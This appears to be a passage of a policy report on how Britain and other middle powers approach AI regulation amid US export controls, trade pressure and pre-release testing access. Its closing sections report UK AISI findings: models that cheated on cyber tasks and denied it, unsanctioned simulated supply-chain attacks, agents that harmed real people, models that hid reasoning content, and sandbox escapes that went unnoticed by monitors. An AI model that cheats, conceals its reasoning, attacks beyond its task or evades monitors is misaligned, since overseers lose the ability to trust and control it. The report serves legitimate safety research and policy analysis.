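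SC Magazine UK adds that Fable came back only after Anthropic introduced nationality checks. These checks could make another cut-off more likely, because Washington could block foreigners without also blocking Americans. The June order deprived American customers of the models too, which gave them a reason to object, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders did so in an open letter.

### How allied governments responded

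Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the EU was also seeking an exemption. The European Commission had only just gained access to Anthropic's latest models and said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

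Many leaders avoided criticising the United States by name in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, attributed the situation to "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), and later compared it to the financial crisis of 2008. Narayan said the situation had direct implications for defence. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about national security by saying Britain should develop "technologies that no one else can do without".

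Fortune (2026) describes a proposal for the EU to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. People in France and South Korea made similar calls for home-grown technology, and *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) describes allies as newly aware of how easily Washington could cut them off. These responses all aimed to secure a supply of AI. None would have required a developer to disclose anything, even though a suspected safety flaw had prompted the order and foreign governments had no legal right to be told about it.

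### AISI's loss of early access

GovAI's figures don't cover pre-release access, which British officials also fear losing. The most useful evidence on such access is what happened to AISI in September 2026.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, although three developers had yet to grant AISI such access in April 2024. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also says the company declined to submit the model. Comparable American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly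 withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), so this could have been one company's decision about one model.

It soon looked more like government policy. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Either American reviewers had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month.

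Washington reversed its request in October, and AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times reported that the change gave developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain, though they could still choose whether to do so.

| What happened | Access affected | Who decided | Was a foreign law the reported cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 late or missing releases, 2018 to 2026 | Market | Developers | In 56 cases, mostly data protection |
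| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Market | US government | No; fear of misuse |
| AISI not given Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Pre-release | Anthropic, while coordinating with the US government | No; the company gave no public explanation |
| White House request about AISI, September 2026 | Pre-release | US government | No; American review came first |

There seems to be no public case of a developer refusing or narrowing a government's pre-release access because of a law. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested on social media that Britain might see American software sooner if it regulated online speech less, but this was his opinion, and neither Anthropic nor the White House gave it as a reason. The lack of a case is only modest reassurance. Few governments have pre-release access, and fewer still combine it with a binding AI law, so developers have had little opportunity to restrict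 access in response to one. A developer could also stop responding to a testing body without saying why.

The EU comes closest to being a case where firm rules reduced access to models. Britain's AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, whereas the EU's ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. Strict AI rules might make a developer hesitate to show European officials an unreleased model, but withholding it would not reliably avoid those rules. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models a company never releases to the public. Britain's earlier access may also reflect its experienced testers and established relationship with Anthropic. And ENISA got Mythos 5 the month after enforcement of the Act's model rules was due to begin, which is hard to explain if Anthropic was avoiding Europe because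 of its law.

### What soft rules bought

Many commentators took the June cut-off as proof of how harmful dependence is. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Fortune that Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" their reliance on American technology. Winter-Levy's Carnegie paper calls the episode a stark reminder that access depends on the whims of the American government. On this view, ministers have good reason to avoid anything that might cause a longer cut-off, including a law that annoys developers or Washington.

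The same events also suggest that Britain's restraint did not make its access to models more secure. Britain had no binding AI law, its testers had helped to check Fable before launch, and its prime minister asked for an exemption. The EU had passed the AI Act. Both lost and regained access to Fable at the same time, because the order applied to all foreigners regardless of how their governments treated AI companies. In September, Britain's voluntary approach did not protect its early access, which was supposed to be the main benefit of that approach.

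Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to a summary in The Next Web. On his account, a British-led network of testers that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If American officials see it that way, making the tests voluntary would do little to reassure them.

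Soft rules may still have encouraged the developers themselves to provide earlier access. AISI saw Mythos Preview months before ENISA saw any version of the model, and GovAI found fewer delays in Britain than in the EU. AISI's expertise may explain the first difference, and data protection enforcement explains much of the second. Neither the June order nor the September request shows how Anthropic or OpenAI would react to a British testing law. Anthropic opposed the June order and wanted its foreign customers back.

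The evidence is therefore stronger against one version of the dependence explanation than the other. If ministers held back because they thought doing so would keep American AI available whatever happened in Washington, they were mistaken by June 2026 at the latest. The narrower fear that a particular law might drive away a particular developer has some support, since companies have delayed products over data protection. But there is no recorded example of a company abandoning a country over a disclosure rule.

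British behaviour after the two scares doesn't settle which view ministers held. A government that feared losing access should have asked for less, but on 19 October it proposed powers over foreign developers. Ministers had first mentioned the plan on 12 October, the day after The Telegraph reported that AISI would get its access back, so they may have waited until access was secure before asking for anything. They may instead have followed Washington's lead on incident reports. According to Constantin, AISI was still testing OpenAI's tools in early December, so the proposal had not ended cooperation, but ministers had not yet written the detailed rules that might have annoyed developers.

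Woodward and Rogoyski warn the United States that unreliable supply can drive other countries to build their own alternatives. The possibility that Washington might switch off the GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own satellite system, Galileo. Few middle powers could afford to build their own frontier AI, so the two researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. An American president could still break such a guarantee, and would probably want something in return for giving it.

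## Tariff threats, technology deals and investment pledges

In 2026 Washington restricted access to AI models more severely than any developer had, so a middle power considering an AI law had to think about how both the American government and the companies would react. Trade records are a good guide to the government's reaction because American officials wrote down which foreign rules they objected to and what they wanted in return. They complained mostly about digital taxes, online speech and food standards, and seldom about AI rules.

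### What Washington threatened

A month after returning to office, President Trump promised to retaliate against governments that burdened American technology companies. In the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), issued on 21 February, he threatened tariffs over any foreign tax, fine or other burden that was "discriminatory, disproportionate" or designed to take money or intellectual property from American companies. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen investigations of digital services taxes, which are levies on the revenue of large online companies, in Britain and five other countries. Trump also ordered a review of British and European rules on online content, and a system through which American companies could report foreign rules that hurt them.

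The White House memorandum does not mention AI, but its terms are broad enough to cover an AI law. Officials deciding how to respond had to consider regulations that could inhibit a company's growth or "intended operation", and any practice that could make a company jeopardise its intellectual property. A duty to hand over an unreleased model for testing might meet both descriptions, but a duty to report an accident within three days would be much harder to fit to either. Trump also complained that foreign rules exposed sensitive American information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators", and a developer could easily make the same complaint about foreign testers.

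In August 2025 Trump widened his tariff threat to all countries with "Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. Butler (2025), in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, reports that he also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips. For a country that wants to run its own AI on American hardware, losing access to chips could be worse than a tariff on cars.

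The tariff threats of 2026 were larger but narrower than earlier ones. *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), written for a campaign group that wants to keep the British digital tax, describes an April threat to impose a "big tariff" on Britain. By the end of June, Trump was threatening a 100 percent tariff on any country with such a tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*).

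American officials were far milder about South Korea's binding AI law. The International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025), describes the law as both an opportunity and "a potential regulatory challenge", and advises companies to send any comments to the Korean science ministry. The guide treats the law as a matter for ordinary lobbying, though governments don't usually make serious threats in such guides.

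### AI rules in the technology deals

Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed a "technology prosperity deal" with the United States in the autumn of 2025. If American officials had wanted a promise of soft AI rules, they could have asked for one in those deals.

Ministers signed the British text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, on 18 September. It lists "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase it does not define, among many subjects on which the two governments "intend" to work together. No clause limits what Britain may require of AI developers. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and the cooperation has to fit within each country's own laws. Lawyers suggested in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* that the deal could still shape how British regulation developed. That is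 plausible, since a minister who has just signed up to "pro-innovation" policy may hesitate to propose something that sounds like the opposite.

British ministers gave up little by using the phrase "pro-innovation". An earlier Conservative government had titled its March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, almost two years before Trump returned to office.

The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) goes slightly further. In it, the two governments also plan to promote understanding of each other's AI guidelines, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable". Harmonising could mean softer Japanese guidelines or firmer American ones. This memorandum is not binding either.

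South Korea agreed to work on "developing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to IANS's *S. Korea, US sign cooperation deal on AI, space, mobile networks*. American and Korean officials would also work together to reduce "operational burdens for technology companies", particularly in data hosting, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). McKenzie (2025) reports in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that neither the Korean deal nor the Japanese one is binding.

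The firmest wording on digital rules is in a trade document, the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). In it, the United States and South Korea "commit to ensure" that American companies face neither discrimination nor "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services, including those on fees for using telecoms networks and on online platforms.

| Text | Wording on AI or digital rules | Status | Limit on demands to AI developers |
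|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | "Advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | Not binding | None |
| US–Japan technology deal, October 2025 | The same, plus a goal of harmonising practices | Not binding | None |
| US–South Korea technology deal, October 2025 | "Developing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and lighter burdens on technology companies | Not binding | None reported |
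| US–South Korea fact sheet, November 2025 | No discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services | Political commitment | Possible, if AI counts as a digital service |

The fact sheet did not mention South Korea's AI law, which had passed almost a year earlier and was due to take effect two months later. The fact sheet was an obvious place to mention the law if Washington had badly wanted to stop it. An American negotiator could still argue that a chatbot is a digital service and that a Korean safety rule is an unnecessary barrier.

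The deals may have had more influence on testing bodies. The Japanese text includes "refocusing" the partnership between the two countries' AI institutes, and the White House summary gives the new emphasis of both Asian institutes as measurement and standards. An institute that concentrates on standards has less reason to ask for an unreleased model. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) also uses the word "refocusing" about Britain, but the text ministers signed doesn't. Still, the British and Japanese texts both include improving the institutes' understanding of advanced models, which is a reason to seek more access.

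### How Washington used the British deal

The British memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate tariff agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* explains that this agreement isn't legally binding either. It committed both sides to further talks on regulation and other barriers to trade. Because the two were linked, Washington could easily put pressure on Britain by withholding cooperation on AI if Britain was slow to make concessions on food.

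The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025, within three months of signing it, while pushing for concessions in areas of trade outside the deal, according to Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) says these areas included rules on food and industrial goods. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* repeats a different list from The New York Times: online safety rules, the digital services tax and food safety.

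AI rules are missing from all these accounts, but Britain had no AI law to complain about. The dispute over online safety better indicates how the US government might have reacted to one. Britain's binding online safety rules apply to American technology companies, and they became an obstacle to a deal on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. A minister drafting an AI bill could reasonably have expected it to become another obstacle.

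Ministers also had tariff preferences to protect. Their 1 December 2025 statement, *UK-US Trade* (UK Parliament, 2025), describes Britain as the only country with a preferential 25 percent rate on steel and mentions a special 10 percent tariff on cars. Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026. In late October, the two governments had still not settled their differences over the digital tax and online safety, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

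### Canada's digital tax

American pressure worked most visibly in Canada. CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump Vows Export Curbs, Tariffs in Digital Tax Reprisal* reports that Trump suspended trade talks in June 2025 over a planned Canadian digital tax he called "egregious", and that Canada backed down hours before the tax was due to take effect. The cause of the reversal is unusually clear because the American demand was specific and Canada gave way within days.

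Canada got little for its concession. At the start of August, Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement to 35 percent. Other governments could conclude that Washington's threats were serious, but that giving in did not protect a country from them.

Some governments held out. Britain considered cutting its 2 percent digital services tax but secured its May 2025 deal without doing so, and the EU declared its digital rules "not on the table", as Butler reports. The British tax raises about £800 million a year, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. If American tariffs cost Britain a hypothetical £8 billion a year, keeping the tax would make financial sense only while the chance of provoking them stayed below 10 percent. Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff raised the possible damage, and in August 2026 the British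 government indicated that it might reconsider the tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, describes this as a concession to renewed American pressure.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A digital tax takes a known sum from a few American companies, so they can easily calculate how much its repeal would save them. Incident reporting costs them very little, and California and New York already require disclosures, which makes it harder to call a British version an attack on American technology. Compulsory testing before release might provoke more anger than a tax, because it could delay a product that Washington regards as a security asset.

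There is some evidence of American pressure on AI rules themselves. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) attributes the EU's decision to pause some of its AI restrictions to pressure from the Trump administration. If a market as large as the EU gave way, smaller countries had reason to worry. However, European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so the cause is less clear than in Canada.

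Canada's reversal was public because the tax was already law and had a starting date. A government that fears the same treatment over AI can avoid a public reversal by never publishing a bill. The Canadian case makes it more believable that ministers elsewhere held back out of caution, but it can't show that any did.

### Investment pledges

Technology companies timed their largest British pledges for the September 2025 deal. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced a combined £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, according to Kirkwood. TechRepublic gives the shares of the two largest investors, and the earlier figures in the table come from Microsoft's own announcements.

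| Pledge | Announced | Amount | Nearest decision on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Australia | October 2023 | A$5 billion | Ministers proposed binding rules eleven months later |
| Microsoft in Britain | November 2023 | £2.5 billion | The Bletchley statement on voluntary testing came four weeks earlier |
| Microsoft in Japan | April 2024 | $2.9 billion | Japan had joined the voluntary Hiroshima code six months earlier |
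| Microsoft in Britain | September 2025 | £22 billion | News of the delayed AI bill came seven months earlier |
| Google in Britain | September 2025 | £5 billion | The same |
| Other companies in Britain | September 2025 | About £4 billion | The same |

An investment pledge is only a plan to spend, and some of these plans predate the political decisions around them. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in the week of the 2025 deal. It had announced the site in January 2024, before Labour promised a binding AI law, so the delay to the bill cannot have attracted the data centre.

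Newspapers often called the suspended agreement a £31 billion deal, but the governments' memorandum commits no money. The companies made their pledges separately, so suspending the agreement did not automatically stop construction. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argues that the suspension exposed the fragility of trying to attract American investment while keeping control of regulation. Ministers did face this difficulty, although the disputed rules covered tax, food and online speech.

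Some of the investors were also not the companies an AI law would burden most. Microsoft accounted for about 71 percent of the £31 billion, and CoreWeave rents out computing power. A testing duty for frontier developers would matter much more to OpenAI and Google than to either of them. If ministers dropped the bill to attract money, they may have worried about gaining a general reputation for regulation rather than the bill's cost to the main investors.

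The largest pledges involving Japan and South Korea were for investment in the United States. Japan committed to invest $550 billion there under the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan's *Memorandum of Understanding With Respect to Strategic Investments*. South Korea promised $350 billion. A memorandum covers $200 billion of that and caps payments at $20 billion a year, so it would take at least ten years to fulfil. Washington chooses the projects and receives 90 percent of the returns once they break even, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). In return, South Korea gets some relief from tariffs.

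Hopes of attracting American money therefore cannot explain these two arrangements. They are evidence that both governments would pay heavily to avoid tariffs, which makes it more surprising that South Korea kept its AI law.

### Why matching dates prove little

Trump signed his memorandum in the same month that the British bill's delay became public, but trade news was so frequent that the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. At least fourteen of the twenty-one months from February 2025 to October 2026 contained an American tariff threat, a trade or technology deal, or a breakdown or restart of talks affecting one of these countries. A decision on AI rules made in a random month would have had about a two-in-three chance of coinciding with such an event.

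The order of events can also mislead. If ministers delay a bill in February and a company invests in September, the ministers may have delayed the bill to win the investment. Or the draft may not have been ready, and the company may have chosen Britain for its customers and engineers. To know which, an outsider would need a record of the company tying its project to the bill, or of officials discussing the two together.

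Dates are better at ruling explanations out. Threats that began in 2025 cannot have caused the voluntary wording of 2023 and 2024.

Alignment with the previous American administration is a more serious possibility, since President Biden's White House had obtained the first voluntary pledges. But his executive order of October 2023 went further and included two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Britain and Japan kept to voluntary arrangements even though they had an American precedent for some binding duties from that autumn until Trump repealed the order in January 2025, which suggests they were not simply following Washington. South Korea's parliament passed its binding law in December 2024, after Trump had won the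 election.

### South Korea and equal treatment

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, accuses South Korea's legislature of a "propensity for protectionist legislation". In Mok (2026), *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, he gives the example of Korean network fees, which favour local telecoms and internet companies over foreign services such as Netflix and Meta. Some foreign services moved their servers to neighbouring countries, and he cites analysis suggesting that this slowed connections for Korean users.

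His complaint about the AI law is narrower. A large foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local agent, a rule that will apply to only a few firms, such as Google and OpenAI. Foreign companies have complained that the law creates uncertainty and harms innovation, while Korean companies complain that it will burden them more than it burdens their foreign competitors. In a survey of 101 local AI start-ups, 98 percent had no system for complying with the law.

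Korean leaders mostly responded with reassurances about the regulatory burden. The science minister said in April 2025 that the government would keep regulation to a minimum, and President Lee Jae-myung urged lawmakers to listen to the industry's concerns. Neither directly answered the charge of favouritism. A better answer is that the law also applies to Korean companies, and that a local agent gives officials an address where they can reach a foreign company, as they already have for its Korean competitors.

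A country that has opened a service sector under World Trade Organization rules must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than similar domestic ones, a principle known as national treatment. A law can break this rule without mentioning nationality if in practice it gives local companies a competitive advantage.

Suppose a country requires safety tests only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Four American companies exceed that figure, while a local rival selling a similar model earns $300 million. Only the American companies would have to pay for testing, so an American negotiator could say that the government had set the threshold to protect the local company. The argument would be weaker against Britain, which has no close rival to the American frontier developers.

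A related principle, most-favoured-nation treatment, forbids governments from favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's. Trump raised a similar objection when he complained that digital taxes "give a complete pass" to China's largest technology companies. A revenue threshold that covered OpenAI but not a Chinese developer with a similarly capable model would invite the same complaint. Governments can reduce this risk by basing the threshold on what a model can do. Trade law also allows exceptions for safety and security if they are not disguised protectionism.

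Winning the legal argument may do little to protect a country from retaliation. The White House memorandum covers "disproportionate" burdens as well as discriminatory ones, so Washington could retaliate against a law that treats every company equally. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since 2019.

South Korea's record fits the idea that governments regulate more readily when their own companies are covered too. Korean developers have to follow the AI law, which makes it easier to defend. But the country's memory chips also make it less vulnerable to American pressure, so its lower dependence could also explain why it regulated. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 while tariff talks continued, and a month later the two governments agreed to set up a working group to implement their technology deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working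 group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). South Korea had kept the law despite accusations of protectionism, and the two countries were still cooperating. In Britain, no minister is known to have given fear of such accusations as a reason for delay.

### Washington's own move towards testing

In June 2026 the Trump administration began to seek some of the access that middle powers had been requesting. In an order signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to create secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and would work with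 officials to choose those partners.

The length of that period was a compromise. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

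The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that this might preview how regulation would work in practice.

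OpenAI soon had its own reason to cooperate. On 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a different political position, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

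The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

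"Alignment" could now mean copying American policy or deferring to American interests, which would call for opposite approaches to AI developers. A government that copied the policy would ask for access to models before release and want some way to stop a dangerous launch, a considerably firmer position than anything Britain or Japan had asked of developers in 2023. If it deferred to American interests instead, it would leave the oversight of American models to Washington and avoid burdening the companies itself.

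Britain's October proposal on incidents looks like copying, while Reynolds's refusal in December to require tests before release looks more like deference. Before 2026, both kinds of alignment led to soft rules, so nobody could tell which one a government was practising.

If the unpublished framework does restrict sharing with foreign governments, a British law requiring early access could leave an American developer unable to obey both governments. The developer would probably obey its own, since Washington had already shown that it could take a model off the market worldwide. Britain would then have to choose between punishing the company and ignoring its own law. Under a voluntary arrangement, Britain would still lose access but would not face that choice. Requiring incident reports would be less likely to cause such a conflict, because a developer can describe an accident without handing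 over the model.

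## Whether governments could use the access they asked for

Pre-release access is useful to a government only if its testers can learn something the developer hasn't already told them. According to the capacity explanation, most middle powers lacked such testers and so had little reason to demand access by law. This is plausible for the smaller institutes but much less so for Britain, where AISI was finding things in American models that surprised its own chief executive.

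### What testers need

AI companies publish plenty of test scores, but a score can mislead anyone who doesn't check how the model achieved it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that AISI had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A government that only counted completed tasks would have credited them with skills they had not shown. Governments need people who can read the record of a run, spot a shortcut and design a better task. Such people are expensive, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has attracted top technical staff for less than the private sector pays.

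Testers also need the right kind of access, and a company can withhold most kinds.

| Access | What a tester can find | Does the developer have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | What anyone could make the model do, including with its safeguards removed | No |
| Public interface | What a customer can get from the model despite its safeguards | No, once the model is on sale |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do, and what it attempts when nothing blocks it | Yes |
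| Full reasoning text | Whether the model's written plans reveal what it is about to do | Usually |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained the model, and what went wrong inside the company | Yes |

A government can learn a fair amount without anyone's permission by testing open-weight models. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another institute with enough computing power could repeat this work, though it would be studying abilities that the leading companies' models had gained months before.

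Testers can learn more from a version of a model without safeguards. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers told the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then watched whether it would attack targets outside the task. They ran the test before release, with the cyber classifiers that block such activity turned off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. With the classifiers on, AISI would have learned how well OpenAI could stop the attacks, but much less about how often the model attempted them.

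Other language models simulated everything in that test, so no real system was at risk. AISI had good reason to be careful, because it had given agents internet access in earlier tests, to match an attacker's tools, and some had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. It could not resume most testing until around the start of October. AISI was therefore short of secure facilities for part of September, while the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from it. A smaller institute would have had fewer people to fix the problem.

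Some testers were also getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing rose, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### The attack on a simulated company

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest test of whether an AI model can break into a company's network. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate systems for the corporate, management and research sides of the business, with protections that included a dedicated computer for administrators. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI planted a weakness for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

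Each model started with a computer on the network and no login details. The testers gave it no help beyond its goal, which was to gain control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
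|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700 in total, which almost any government could afford. Far fewer could assemble a team like the one that spent five months building the network, so for this kind of test a shortage of staff matters more than a shortage of computing power.

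The results also show why testers need time. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours. Officials with one day's access would have seen many unfinished attacks and might have concluded that the network was safe.

This test gave Britain information that it could not have found elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then watched the same model defeat a hardened network in every run it completed. The two organisations used different targets, so both may be right, but a government relying only on Irregular's result would have been less worried.

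AISI's network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one in several ways. Nobody was on duty to respond to an intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outer computers. But real networks often contain old, forgotten systems that make them easier to attack.

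The result in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) was possible because OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. AISI tested this version from 10 to 13 November. If it had used the public interface, it would have been testing the safeguards as well as the model. The paper covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models later. If those companies refuse to supply versions without safeguards, nobody outside them will be able to compare the models fairly.

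OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, days after AISI's tests ended. It rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, a rating for models that it says can carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results supported the rating, and when AISI published them on 1 December, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI could act on the findings by strengthening its safeguards or limiting who could use the model. If British officials had thought the safeguards too weak, they could have said so, but they had no legal power to delay the launch.

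### Models that are harder to monitor

The next day, AISI published a second piece of work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is about monitors, which are programs, usually other AI models, that check what an AI agent does and read the reasoning it writes as it plans. A good monitor can stop an agent before it causes harm. AISI had warned in May that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

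According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI had tested got past about six minutes. As models become able to work out more without writing it down, a monitor that reads their reasoning can catch less.

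AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they would hide something unprompted.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs, which is still worrying. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the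 most complicated actions.

To see the trend, AISI needed repeated access to successive models from more than one developer. For the sandbox test, it needed a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards. To test what the models left out, it needed their full reasoning, which customers often see only in summary. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that monitoring sometimes changes how a model performs, so even with good access, a test may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

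Developers are best placed to act on these results, because they decide how to train their models and whether to keep the reasoning readable. Businesses can also give their monitors more to read, but they can't avoid a model if they don't know which one it is. The newest model in the sandbox test, which AISI called DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts, and the institute did not disclose whose it was. This confidentiality may be a condition of early access, but it also means that an MP alarmed by the figure does not know which company to question.

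### How the smaller institutes compare

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. AISI is unusually well funded, at £80 million a year by Metreweli's figure. The Canadian government allotted C$50 million over five years to the institute it opened in November 2024, which averages less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Singapore assigned the work to an existing university research centre.

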